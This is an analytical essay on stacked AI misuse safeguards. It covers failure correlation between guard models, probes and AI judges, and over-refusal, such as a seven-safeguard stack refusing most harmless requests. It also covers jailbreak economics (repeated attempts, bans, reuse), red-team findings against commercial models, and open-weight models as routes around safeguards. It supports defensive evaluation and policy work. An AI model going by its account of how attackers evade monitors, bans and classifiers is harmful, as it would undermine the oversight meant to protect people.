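Interactions between safeguards show up much more clearly in how the stack treated harmless requests. JailbreakBench includes 100 harmless requests written to match its harmful ones. When tested separately, the seven safeguards refused 60 of the harmless requests between them. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself.

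Luck in the search can't explain this, because there was no search and the count was the same in all three runs. The likely reason is that two of the safeguards change what the model does instead of simply blocking. The refusal prompt changes the model's instructions, and voting replaces the original request with altered copies. Together they cause refusals that neither causes alone.

The full stack refused 398 of 400 harmless requests from OR-Bench, a collection that tests for excessive refusals, while the bare model refused 16% of them. Removing the guard model hardly helped, because the remaining six safeguards still refused 82 of the 100 matched harmless requests and let through 57% of the attacks.

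These figures come from a rule that blocks a request if any one safeguard flags it. Each new safeguard therefore adds its own false alarms, so a stack can become useless to honest users well before it becomes hard to attack.

### How far the results reach

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, which is the same size and age as Vicuna but refuses more readily. With no safeguard, the search succeeded on only 15% of requests, and the three control correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, too far apart for any comparison. Difficulty explained 34% of the correlation between safeguards, about half as much as on Vicuna. Together, the six safeguards other than the guard model let through 6.3% of attacks, compared with a predicted 1.3% and 5.3% for the best of the six alone. The full stack let through none of the 300 attacks, but it also refused all 500 harmless requests.

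Both models are small and date from 2023, and the experiment doesn't show whether larger commercial systems behave the same way. The tests covered single messages, not longer conversations. The two filters and the two probes were also lenient, because Alotaibi and Ahmed had tuned them to block 1% of a set of ordinary instructions. Stricter settings might have stopped more attacks, but they would also have blocked more ordinary instructions.

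The automatic grading was another weak point. One of the two researchers labelled 618 answers by hand, mostly ones that were difficult for the grader, and marked more of them as harmful than the grader had. Using the hand labels raised the attack success rates by up to six points but did not change the main finding. With those labels, no pair of safeguards exceeded the control.

### Two judges, or a judge and a rulebook

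A second experiment avoids some of these problems because its barriers mostly worked. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested gates for AI agents, models that act through software tools and could, for instance, delete a database. A gate checks each action before the agent carries it out. One gate was a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in the action's text. The others were AI judges, general-purpose chat models that read the action and give a verdict.

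Yang ran all the gates on the same 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which they should have blocked, so the results show directly how often two gates missed the same one. Yang also gave the rules, but not the judges, a human-written description of each action. Withholding it from the rules changed their result on only 2 of the 560.

| Pair | Each misses | Product rule | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
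| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| The rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Two judges together missed almost five times as many attacks as the product rule predicts, while the rules and a judge together missed very close to the predicted number. Yang calculates how many independent barriers a pair is equivalent to by dividing the logarithm of its joint miss rate by the logarithm of its typical individual miss rate. For the two judges, this gives ln 0.052 ÷ ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so adding the second judge was equivalent to adding about a third of an independent one.

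These figures count an action as caught if a gate referred it to a human. If a referral counts as a miss instead, any two of the four main judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 independent barriers, and the rules paired with a judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1.

Using a second judge from another company did not solve the problem. A judge from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, were together equivalent to about 1.3 independent judges. That fits with *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which found that different language models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models share more of their errors. As with Vicuna, some of the overlap must come from cases that are hard for any judge. Yang's estimates of that share range from 32% to 62%, depending on the method.

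Improving one gate also did not always improve the stack. Extra rules for cloud services cut the share of actions that the rules missed from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals as misses. But the judges were already catching nearly all of those actions, so the extra rules caught nothing that had got past any group of three judges.

The near-perfect result for rules and judges calls for some caution. Few actions got past both, and Yang concludes only that the data show no correlation, not that the two are independent. On another team's set of risky programs, where every gate missed most cases, the overlap between the rules' and judges' misses was about halfway between complete overlap and what independence would produce. The rules also missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a field they had not been written for, and a barrier that weak adds little even if it fails independently. The experiment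 also did not include anyone deliberately trying to get past the gates.

### A system in commercial use

The best public evidence from a system in commercial use concerns Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's guard models meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are named after the constitution, or written list of rules, that the developers use to generate training examples.

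The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), supplemented the model's own refusals with two guard models, one checking the user's input and the other checking the answer. Sharma and colleagues justified the combination with the Swiss cheese model. They were most concerned about universal jailbreaks, single approaches that get detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field. A universal jailbreak is a common cause of failure across the barriers, because it defeats every safeguard on question after question.

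Anthropic's summary *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports two tests with outside participants. In the first, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to get a model guarded by a prototype of the classifiers to answer ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single approach that worked on all ten, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In a later week-long public challenge, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours testing a lighter version with eight questions. Four got through all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

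An automated test also ran 10,000 jailbreak attempts against the lighter version. Adding the guard models reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Both rates reflect the model's own refusals, so the comparison correctly accounts for that shared barrier. The guard models let through about one in twenty of the attacks that the model would have answered. They increased computation by 23.7% and raised refusals of ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points, an increase too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

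### The successor

In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues described a replacement that combines a guard model with a probe (*Constitutional Classifiers++*). They developed it in steps and had paid testers attack each version. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when one approach got answers to more than five of eight harmful questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

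| System | Added computing cost, first version = 100 | Attempts by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, rebuilt | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One guard model that reads request and answer together | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| A small guard model, then a larger one | 28 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a guard model | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

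Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic says the system requires roughly 1% more computation.

The final system clearly uses less computation, but it is less certain that it protects better. If it were as easy to beat as the first, testers making 198,000 attempts would find about four vulnerabilities on average, but they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The versions also guarded different models, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the rewards and half of the questions as testing went on. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two guard models, though this took considerable effort and automated tools.

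Anthropic also reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% in the first paper to 0.05%. The rebuilt first version refused only 0.073%, so the fall from that version is about a third. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

These refusal rates are all far below the 83% for the seven-member stack, partly because most people who use Claude never ask about anything close to a weapon. The safeguards are also arranged differently. Any safeguard in the stack could refuse a request on its own. In the final system, if the probe flags an exchange, the guard model checks it too, and the system decides using a weighted average of the two scores. Out of a million ordinary requests, the probe sends about 55,000 to the guard model, and the system refuses about 500.

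### Did the probe and the guard model make different mistakes?

Cunningham and colleagues examined this by comparing how the probe and two guard models ranked about 7,000 exchanges from earlier testing by how suspicious they were. The guard models' rankings were closer to each other than to the probe's. Combining the probe with the larger guard model stopped clearly more attacks than either did alone, while combining the two guard models brought only a modest gain.

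So adding a barrier that works on different information helped more than adding a second barrier of the same kind, much as in Yang's experiment. This was true even though the probe was trained on the same set of exchanges as the guard models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google's work on its own models, likewise found that probes complement guard models in detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. It also found that both kinds of safeguard perform poorly on inputs that differ from their training data. An unfamiliar kind of attack could therefore get past both.

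The comparison of rankings is weaker evidence than a count of the attacks that both safeguards miss, because two safeguards can rank thousands of exchanges differently and still both let through the few that matter. Cunningham and colleagues also chose the weights for each combination using the same exchanges they tested it on, which slightly inflates the results, although equal weights did nearly as well.

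The order of the two stages limits how much the difference between them helps. When both safeguards examine every exchange, each may catch attacks that the other misses. In the final system, the guard model examines only the exchanges that the probe flags. Cunningham and colleagues set the probe to flag about one exchange in eighteen, far more than the system refuses, so that few attacks should get past it. But the guard model cannot catch an attack that the probe fails to flag.

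## What changes when a person is looking for the gap?

A pathogen goes wherever water, hands and flies happen to carry it. Someone who wants a harmful answer from an AI model can try thousands of times, learn from each refusal, reuse a jailbreak that works, and switch to another service if the first is too well guarded. A barrier that stops 99.9% of what reaches it may therefore give much less protection against a person than against a pathogen.

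### Microbes adapt too

Pathogens also get many chances, because one infected person can shed billions of them. The survivors pass on whatever helped them survive. Chloramphenicol became the standard drug for typhoid in the late 1940s, and large outbreaks of resistant typhoid followed in the early 1970s. Bacteria that live in chlorinated pipes can become more tolerant of chlorine. Some bacteria pass resistance genes to other species, which spreads an adaptation somewhat as publication spreads a jailbreak.

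But mutations are random, and when chlorine kills a bacterium, the others don't learn from its failure. A resistant strain also has to travel physically from host to host. Typhoid bacteria took more than twenty years to develop large-scale resistance to chloramphenicol, while testers have bypassed new AI safeguards within hours. An engineer can usually assume that a water filter will work about as well next year as it does now.

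### A thousand attempts

Suppose a guard model misses one harmful request in 1,000, and someone makes 1,000 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A water filter that misses one in a thousand cholera bacteria would cut a million to a thousand, which is often too few to make anyone ill. An AI safeguard with the same miss rate may still fail to stop a person seeking harmful information, because that person may need only one answer.

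The 63% is a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent. Someone who sends exactly the same text a thousand times may fail every time, since a guard model usually gives the same text the same score. A person who varies their approach may succeed far more often than once in 1,000 tries. The miss rate also depends on the attack. The guard model that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested let through 3% of attacks from one search and 19% from another.

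OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the attacker gets n attempts and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. A model that resists 99.9% of independent attempts would pass about 90% of the time when n is 100, but only about 37% when n is 1,000.

### Barriers that act on the person

Now suppose that each blocked attempt carries a 5% chance that the company closes the account. Every attempt ends in success, a ban, or a refusal after which the person can try again. If p is the chance of success and b is the chance of a ban after a blocked attempt, the chance that success comes before a ban is:

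p ÷ (p + (1 − p)b) = 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 2%

The average account lasts about 20 attempts.

| Chance of a ban after each blocked attempt | Chance of success per account | Accounts needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100%, eventually | 1 |
| 1% | 9% | 11 |
| 5% | 2% | 51 |
| 20% | 0.5% | 201 |

When a guard model judges each request separately, a person who keeps trying is more likely to get through eventually. Monitoring makes repeated attempts riskier, because each failure adds to the evidence against the person. The person needs roughly b ÷ p accounts to succeed, where b is the chance of a ban and p is the miss rate, so doubling the chance of a ban helps about as much as halving the miss rate.

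However, someone with 50 accounts is back to a 63% chance of success. Bans leave the average number of attempts needed at 1,000 and only spread them over more accounts, so their value depends on how hard it is to get another account. Getting 50 accounts is a nuisance if each takes only an email address, but a serious obstacle if each requires a different identity document. Monitoring therefore depends heavily on identity checks, especially since people already open fake accounts in bulk for distillation.

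Public health officials have had the same problem. Mary Mallon, a cook in New York, carried typhoid without feeling ill. Officials released her from quarantine in 1910 after she promised to stop cooking. She later took a job in a hospital kitchen under another name, and in 1915 officials traced an outbreak there to her.

Bans also affect honest users. At the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's probe and guard model, an honest user who sent 10,000 requests would get about five refusals. If each refusal carried a 5% chance of a ban, that user would have a 23% chance of losing the account. A company can't sensibly ban people at random after single refusals, so it has to look for patterns.

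OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and describes several steps short of a ban. When an account reaches a set level of risk, OpenAI may review it more closely, block more of its requests, or ask the user to apply for a programme for verified professionals. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each end user, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole business. OpenAI also makes GPT-6 Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk. This lowers p in the formula for the people most likely to be looking for a gap, without raising refusals for everyone else.

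Most tests of safeguards probably leave out account bans. The paid testers of Anthropic's final system made 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability. If the system had blocked even a tenth of those attempts, and each blocked attempt had carried a 5% risk of a ban, a real attacker would have lost about a thousand accounts.

### Learning from refusals

A person learns something from each refusal about what the safeguards catch, and keeps that knowledge even if the account is banned. Suppose the first attempt has a one-in-1,000 chance of success, and the person learns enough from each failure to make the next attempt 1% more likely to succeed. The chance of at least one success then reaches 50% after about 210 attempts, instead of about 690 without learning. If each attempt carries a 5% risk of a ban, the person goes through about ten accounts instead of 35.

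Developers deliberately give testers feedback that helps them find weak points faster. OpenAI let outside testers of GPT-5.6 read its safety monitor's reasoning and see immediately what its classifiers had flagged. Ordinary users see neither. Because testers have this extra access, the time they take is a poor estimate of how long someone without it would need.

Developers can also learn from failed attempts. A blocked request leaves a record, and a thousand slightly different versions of it may reveal what someone is trying to do.

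### Reusing a success

Every user of a hosted model faces the same safeguards, so a jailbreak that one person finds can work for all of them. If an expert spends ten hours finding a jailbreak and a thousand people copy it, the effort averages 36 seconds per person.

Anthropic's proposed scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks takes reuse into account. It combines four scores: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can obtain it. The last score is highest for a jailbreak that is already public and zero for one that a trusted tester keeps secret.

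A jailbreak that works across tasks helps most when an attacker needs many answers. OpenAI expects that someone trying to cause severe biological harm would need repeated, tailored help over several steps, and it relies on refusals, blocks and bans to hinder them at each step. If a plan needs ten answers and each requires its own search, the attacker in the example would make about 10,000 attempts and have 500 accounts banned. With a universal jailbreak, only the first answer requires a search, so the attacker would lose about 50 accounts.

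Several layers of safeguards do not necessarily stop attackers from reusing attacks developed elsewhere. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, found that attacks developed without access to a particular stack of safeguards still succeeded against it 33% of the time.

### Moving to the weakest route

In the invented family, filtering the water cut the child's exposure from 100 organisms a day to 46. If the organisms could choose their route, all 100 would travel on fingers and the filter would not reduce the child's exposure.

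Suppose that 100 people want help with a crime. Sixty use a service that lets through 1% of such requests, and forty use one that lets through half. On average, 20.6 succeed. If the first service cuts its rate to 0.1%, 20.06 succeed. If everyone knows which service is weaker and can switch freely, 50 succeed, no matter how good the first service's safeguards are. Downloading an open-weight model may be even easier than switching services.

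Few people are that well informed, and switching may get them less useful help even if the jailbreak succeeds, because the service with weaker safeguards may also have a weaker model. The calculation for free switching is therefore a worst case, but it is closer to the truth for determined attackers, who have the most reason to compare services.

A single model can be better protected against some kinds of misuse than others. In a talk called *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, said that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. A test result in one field is therefore weak evidence about the others. The difference doesn't offer a way round the biological safeguards, because someone who wants to make a weapon gains nothing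 by asking about fraud instead.

### Do testers still get through?

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, UK AISI said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. But finding them was getting harder for some models and kinds of request. UK AISI reported a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours. The comparison covers only two models and requests for biological misuse. Davies attributes such improvements to developers' effort and investment rather than to more capable models.

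The results from 2026 are mixed. In February, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software does more of the searching for jailbreaks, expert hours will become a less useful measure of difficulty, because an attacker could pay for computing instead of skilled labor.

In June, UK AISI tested the launch version of Claude Fable 5. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, UK AISI took a few hours to find a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and about two days to extend it to multi-step tasks. It did not get the model to complete long malicious tasks. UK AISI warned that these times do not measure how robust Fable's safeguards are compared with others, because the testing period was short and the methods were new.

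UK AISI had more success with GPT-5.6 the following month. By OpenAI's account, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours, and some of them worked for long tasks. OpenAI worked to fix each one, but UK AISI expected to find similar ones with further testing.

These results show that skilled testers could still find universal jailbreaks in a leading commercial system in mid-2026. They do not show whether jailbreaks became harder to find between 2025 and 2026, because the 40-fold increase concerned biology and the tests of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 concerned cybersecurity. The testers of GPT-5.6 also had help that real attackers lack.

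Developers reported better results in September. Four private organisations looked for serious jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak. Critical is the highest of five levels on Anthropic's scale, so this does not rule out less serious jailbreaks.

### Is it worth slowing people down?

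Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. OpenAI expects any model to have some universal jailbreaks, and aims to ensure that they take considerable time and effort to find.

This can be worthwhile even if every safeguard eventually fails. A 40-fold increase would turn a ten-minute jailbreak into a seven-hour one, and many people who would spend ten minutes will not spend that long. Those who continue have to make more attempts, which gives monitoring more chances to detect them. In the ban example, someone who needs ten attempts will usually succeed before losing an account, while someone who needs a thousand will lose about fifty accounts.

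Delay also gives defenders time. OpenAI argues that GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing software vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks, so wide access lets defenders repair their systems before attackers' tools improve. That argument applies only to cybersecurity, and OpenAI acknowledges that the opportunity may narrow as models become more capable.

Anthropic also tries to make the easiest gaps less useful. It sets Fable's guard models to block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary may then unlock only answers that would have done little harm. The margin also means that honest users get more refusals.

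Making gaps expensive to find is a weaker defence against an attacker with plenty of money and patience. Anthropic judges in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, who can also best afford a long search. The expense also offers little protection once someone publishes what they found.

### Patching every copy at once

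Because everyone uses the same system, a jailbreak can be reused, but the developer can also repair the system for everyone at once. An improvement to the guard model on a hosted service covers every user's next request, whereas aid workers who find a fault in a latrine design have to visit every household that has one.

In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same, and concluded that the jailbreak had exposed none of Fable's special abilities. But the US government had already responded by restricting foreign access to the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone. A developer can also do this only with a hosted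 service.

When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, less than three weeks later, a new guard model blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. False refusals will accumulate if developers respond to every new jailbreak by blocking more without also making the guard models more precise. Anthropic did some of this work over the summer and reports that Fable 5.1's safeguards raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch.

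OpenAI measured the effect of a repair more directly. Its automated search found a universal jailbreak that barely reduced the capability of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. The safeguards cut the jailbroken model's score to 10.0%, and further repairs cut it to zero.

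A zero for one attack does not mean that others will fail. Anthropic notes that ordinary software flaws are generally easier to find and fix than jailbreaks. A programmer can often correct a faulty line of code, but no single line determines what a guard model misses. Anthropic's severity scale allows for jailbreaks that exploit a basic ability of the model and have no quick fix. A developer also has to know about a jailbreak before fixing it, and criminals who use one have reason to keep it secret. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore pay or invite outsiders to look for and report jailbreaks.

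OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest that repairs can last. Neither the cybersecurity jailbreaks reported against earlier models nor systematic variations of known attacks produced working exploits on OpenAI's benchmark. But when OpenAI searched for new techniques, it found jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, which it also had to repair.

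## What can one developer's barriers achieve while other routes stay open?

When a developer repairs a hosted model, the other models a person could use are unaffected. In the terms of the sanitation trials, the repair raises efficacy but not completeness. For AI, completeness is the share of all attempted misuse that encounters a safeguard, and coverage is the share of providers that have safeguards.

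### When people switch

Suppose that 60% of the people who want help with a crime start with one developer's service, and its safeguards turn away 90% of them. Everyone else uses an open-weight model with no safeguards. If nobody switches, the safeguards prevent 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of the help that people would otherwise have got. If some people do switch, the share prevented is:

completeness × efficacy × (1 − share who switch × relative help)

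Relative help is how useful the open-weight model is to them compared with the guarded one.

| Share of refused people who switch | Relative help from the open-weight model | Help prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 54% |
| Half | 100% | 27% |
| All | 100% | 0% |
| All | 50% | 27% |
| All | 10% | 49% |

If other companies added equally good safeguards, completeness might rise to 90%, and the safeguards would prevent 81% of the help as long as nobody switched. They would still prevent none of it if everyone switched to an equally useful open-weight model.

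People who switch services after a refusal are hard to count because they look like any other new user on the next one. Researchers can more easily measure how good the alternative is.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers usually measure how far an open-weight model lags by finding the closed model it matches and counting the months between their releases. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, does this for cybersecurity. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. UK AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks.

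The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on the cybersecurity version in October. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March scored 157 and its GPT-5.5 from April scored 162, while the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the group's earlier estimates, and Raschka (2026) gives the most recent figure in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*.

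| Measured by | Date | Subject | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Most of 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months |

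These figures don't form a trend, because the subjects and tests differ. The gap also depends on when in a release cycle it is measured. Raschka found that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. Neither Kimi nor the closed model it matched had changed, but the gap grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model.

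How far open models appear to lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers may prepare their models for public tests, deliberately or not, so the longer figure is probably closer to what a user would notice on an unfamiliar task.

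A gap of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. Epoch AI equates its four-month average gap from May with the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the best open-weight model for cybersecurity at its release, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

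But open-weight models can cost attackers less. UK AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models, though V4-Pro got less far. A criminal on a budget may accept a weaker model if it allows many more attempts.

### Why nobody can recall a release

Guard models and account checks run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply when someone downloads a model's weights and runs it elsewhere. Only the trained refusals remain, and UK AISI describes these as often easy to reverse.

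A developer also has no control over copies of its model on other people's machines. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026, nobody could use it. If Z.ai withdrew GLM-5.3 from its website, everyone who had already downloaded it could keep running and sharing it. Precautions therefore have to come before publication. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai held the weights back for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register for access to their most capable cybersecurity models, and this requirement has no end date.

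Some open-weight models have few safeguards to remove. In tests by the non-profit SaferAI, described in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They published this for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but UK AISI, which sells no models, also reports that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of open-weight models.

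### Copies do not dilute

A new latrine can help fairly soon because faeces already in a river become more dilute as they travel and the pathogens in them gradually die. Model weights do not degrade with age or copying, so one release can supply any number of people, and better safeguards on later models do not affect the copies already released.

A model's usefulness to a criminal may still decline. Once a company has fixed a flaw in its software, a model's ability to exploit that flaw is useless against updated machines. Pathogens die without anyone's help, but this decline happens only as fast as defenders fix flaws and install the updates.

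Information also adds up differently from pathogens. In Briscoe's example, the organisms in the red and blue cups added up, so removing either cup lowered the dose. But two models that explain the same procedure equally well are hardly more useful than one. Closing one route may therefore leave a person with just as much help, and only closing the last route would reduce it. The exceptions are when the models provide different information or when a person uses one to check another.

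### How much does the help achieve?

A dose-response curve makes sense for AI misuse if the dose is the amount of useful help a person gets and the response is the chance that their plan succeeds. Researchers call the improvement from AI "uplift" and measure it by giving some people AI and others only the internet, then comparing how well they do.

Suppose a plan has four steps that a person can learn from a screen and a fifth that takes practised hands. Without AI, the person has a 50% chance of getting each of the first four right and a 2% chance with the fifth. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the plan is:

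0.5⁴ × 0.02 ≈ 0.13%

If AI raises the chance of success at each of the first four steps to 90%, the total chance rises tenfold, to 1.3%. Even perfect advice on those steps could not raise it above 2%. Partial help can raise it much less. If the person has no chance at one of the four steps without AI, help with only the other three leaves the total at zero.

Two studies published in February 2026 measured uplift in biology, one on computers and the other in a laboratory. In the computer study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 people with little biology experience worked on difficult problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for some of them. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a margin of error from 2.63 to 6.87. Experts had taken four of the tests without AI, and the novices with AI did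 better than them on three. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

Almost 90% of participants told Zhang and colleagues that safeguards had caused them little difficulty in getting information that could be used for harm. Participants could use several companies' models, so a refusal from one would not necessarily have stopped them.

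In the laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran an eight-week randomised trial with 153 novices in the summer of 2025. Participants worked without a teacher on tasks that together model the production of a virus. The trial used models without safety classifiers, so it measured what the models could contribute rather than what safeguards would let through.

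Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence of tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. Combining the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. The models often suggested wrong materials for one of the tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

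The fourfold gain on screen and much smaller gain at the bench are consistent with manual skill being the main obstacle. The comparison is loose because the studies used different people, tasks and scoring. Both tested models from 2025. Anthropic later found that Fable 5 could have given a malicious user capabilities unavailable elsewhere, which suggests that models can now provide more help, but the finding doesn't show how many people could carry out the physical work.

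Cyberattacks have no such bottleneck. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six recent Firefox releases for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that Firefox's developer, Mozilla, had published but not yet delivered to users. When a model can do the work itself, attacks depend much less on the user's skill and more on the gap between open and closed models.

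### The case for buying time

Many supporters of strong safeguards accept that open-weight models will catch up with closed ones. They argue that the months before then are valuable because defenders can use the best closed models while most attackers cannot. UK AISI calls this period preparation time.

The main example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and released only to selected organisations. Fasano and colleagues say that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a similar model. They consider GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, the first such model. In October, GLM-5.3 still scored slightly lower than Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index (160 against 165), so by that measure the head start had lasted six months and was not quite over.

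Defenders have to fix vulnerabilities as well as find them. If they fix a fifth of the remaining vulnerabilities each month, 51% will be left after three months and 26% after six. Lengthening their head start from three months to six would then halve the number left for attackers to find when their models catch up. If defenders fix only a twentieth each month, the same three extra months would reduce the share left from 86% to 74%. Publishing a fix can also help attackers before it protects anyone, as the Firefox experiment shows, so defenders get the full benefit of a head start only if their fixes reach users quickly.

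Defenders can keep a six-month lead over attackers even if open models eventually match each closed model, as long as every new closed model has good safeguards and open models stay six months behind. If attackers stole a new closed model's weights, defenders would immediately lose that lead.

### The case that safeguards mostly burden honest users

Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 2026) that good open-weight models had made the dispute over restricting Mythos pointless. On this view, a criminal whom Anthropic refuses will download an open-weight model instead, while a security worker or biologist who follows the rules has to apply for access, wait and put up with false refusals. Open-weight models also benefit such people, who, UK AISI notes, can run them privately, adapt them and rely on them not to change.

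Others doubt that the restrictions withheld much even before open models caught up. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers can find many of the same bugs without Mythos. In September, the security commentator Adrian Sanabria wrote that opportunistic attackers did well enough with vulnerabilities that had been public for years. Sanabria had seen no increase in attacks using previously unknown ones (*There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, 2026). If attackers don't need new vulnerabilities, a better tool for finding them gives them little extra help.

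Lambert (2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*) thinks the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April. In this view, there would have been more security incidents, but the leak would have sped up existing trends rather than suddenly changed the risk. Finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. For the Firefox attack to work, for example, the attacker also has to get victims to visit a particular website.

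### What each side predicts

If safeguards give defenders time to prepare, serious attacks should increase when an open-weight model gains a dangerous ability, not when a closed model first has it. The damage should be worst where defenders did not use the time between those two events, such as in software that nobody updates. More time between them should mean less damage.

If safeguards mostly burden honest users, releasing a capable open-weight model should do little to change the trend in attacks, because attackers already had what they needed. Relaxing the safeguards on closed models afterwards should also have little effect on crime, while letting legitimate users get more done.

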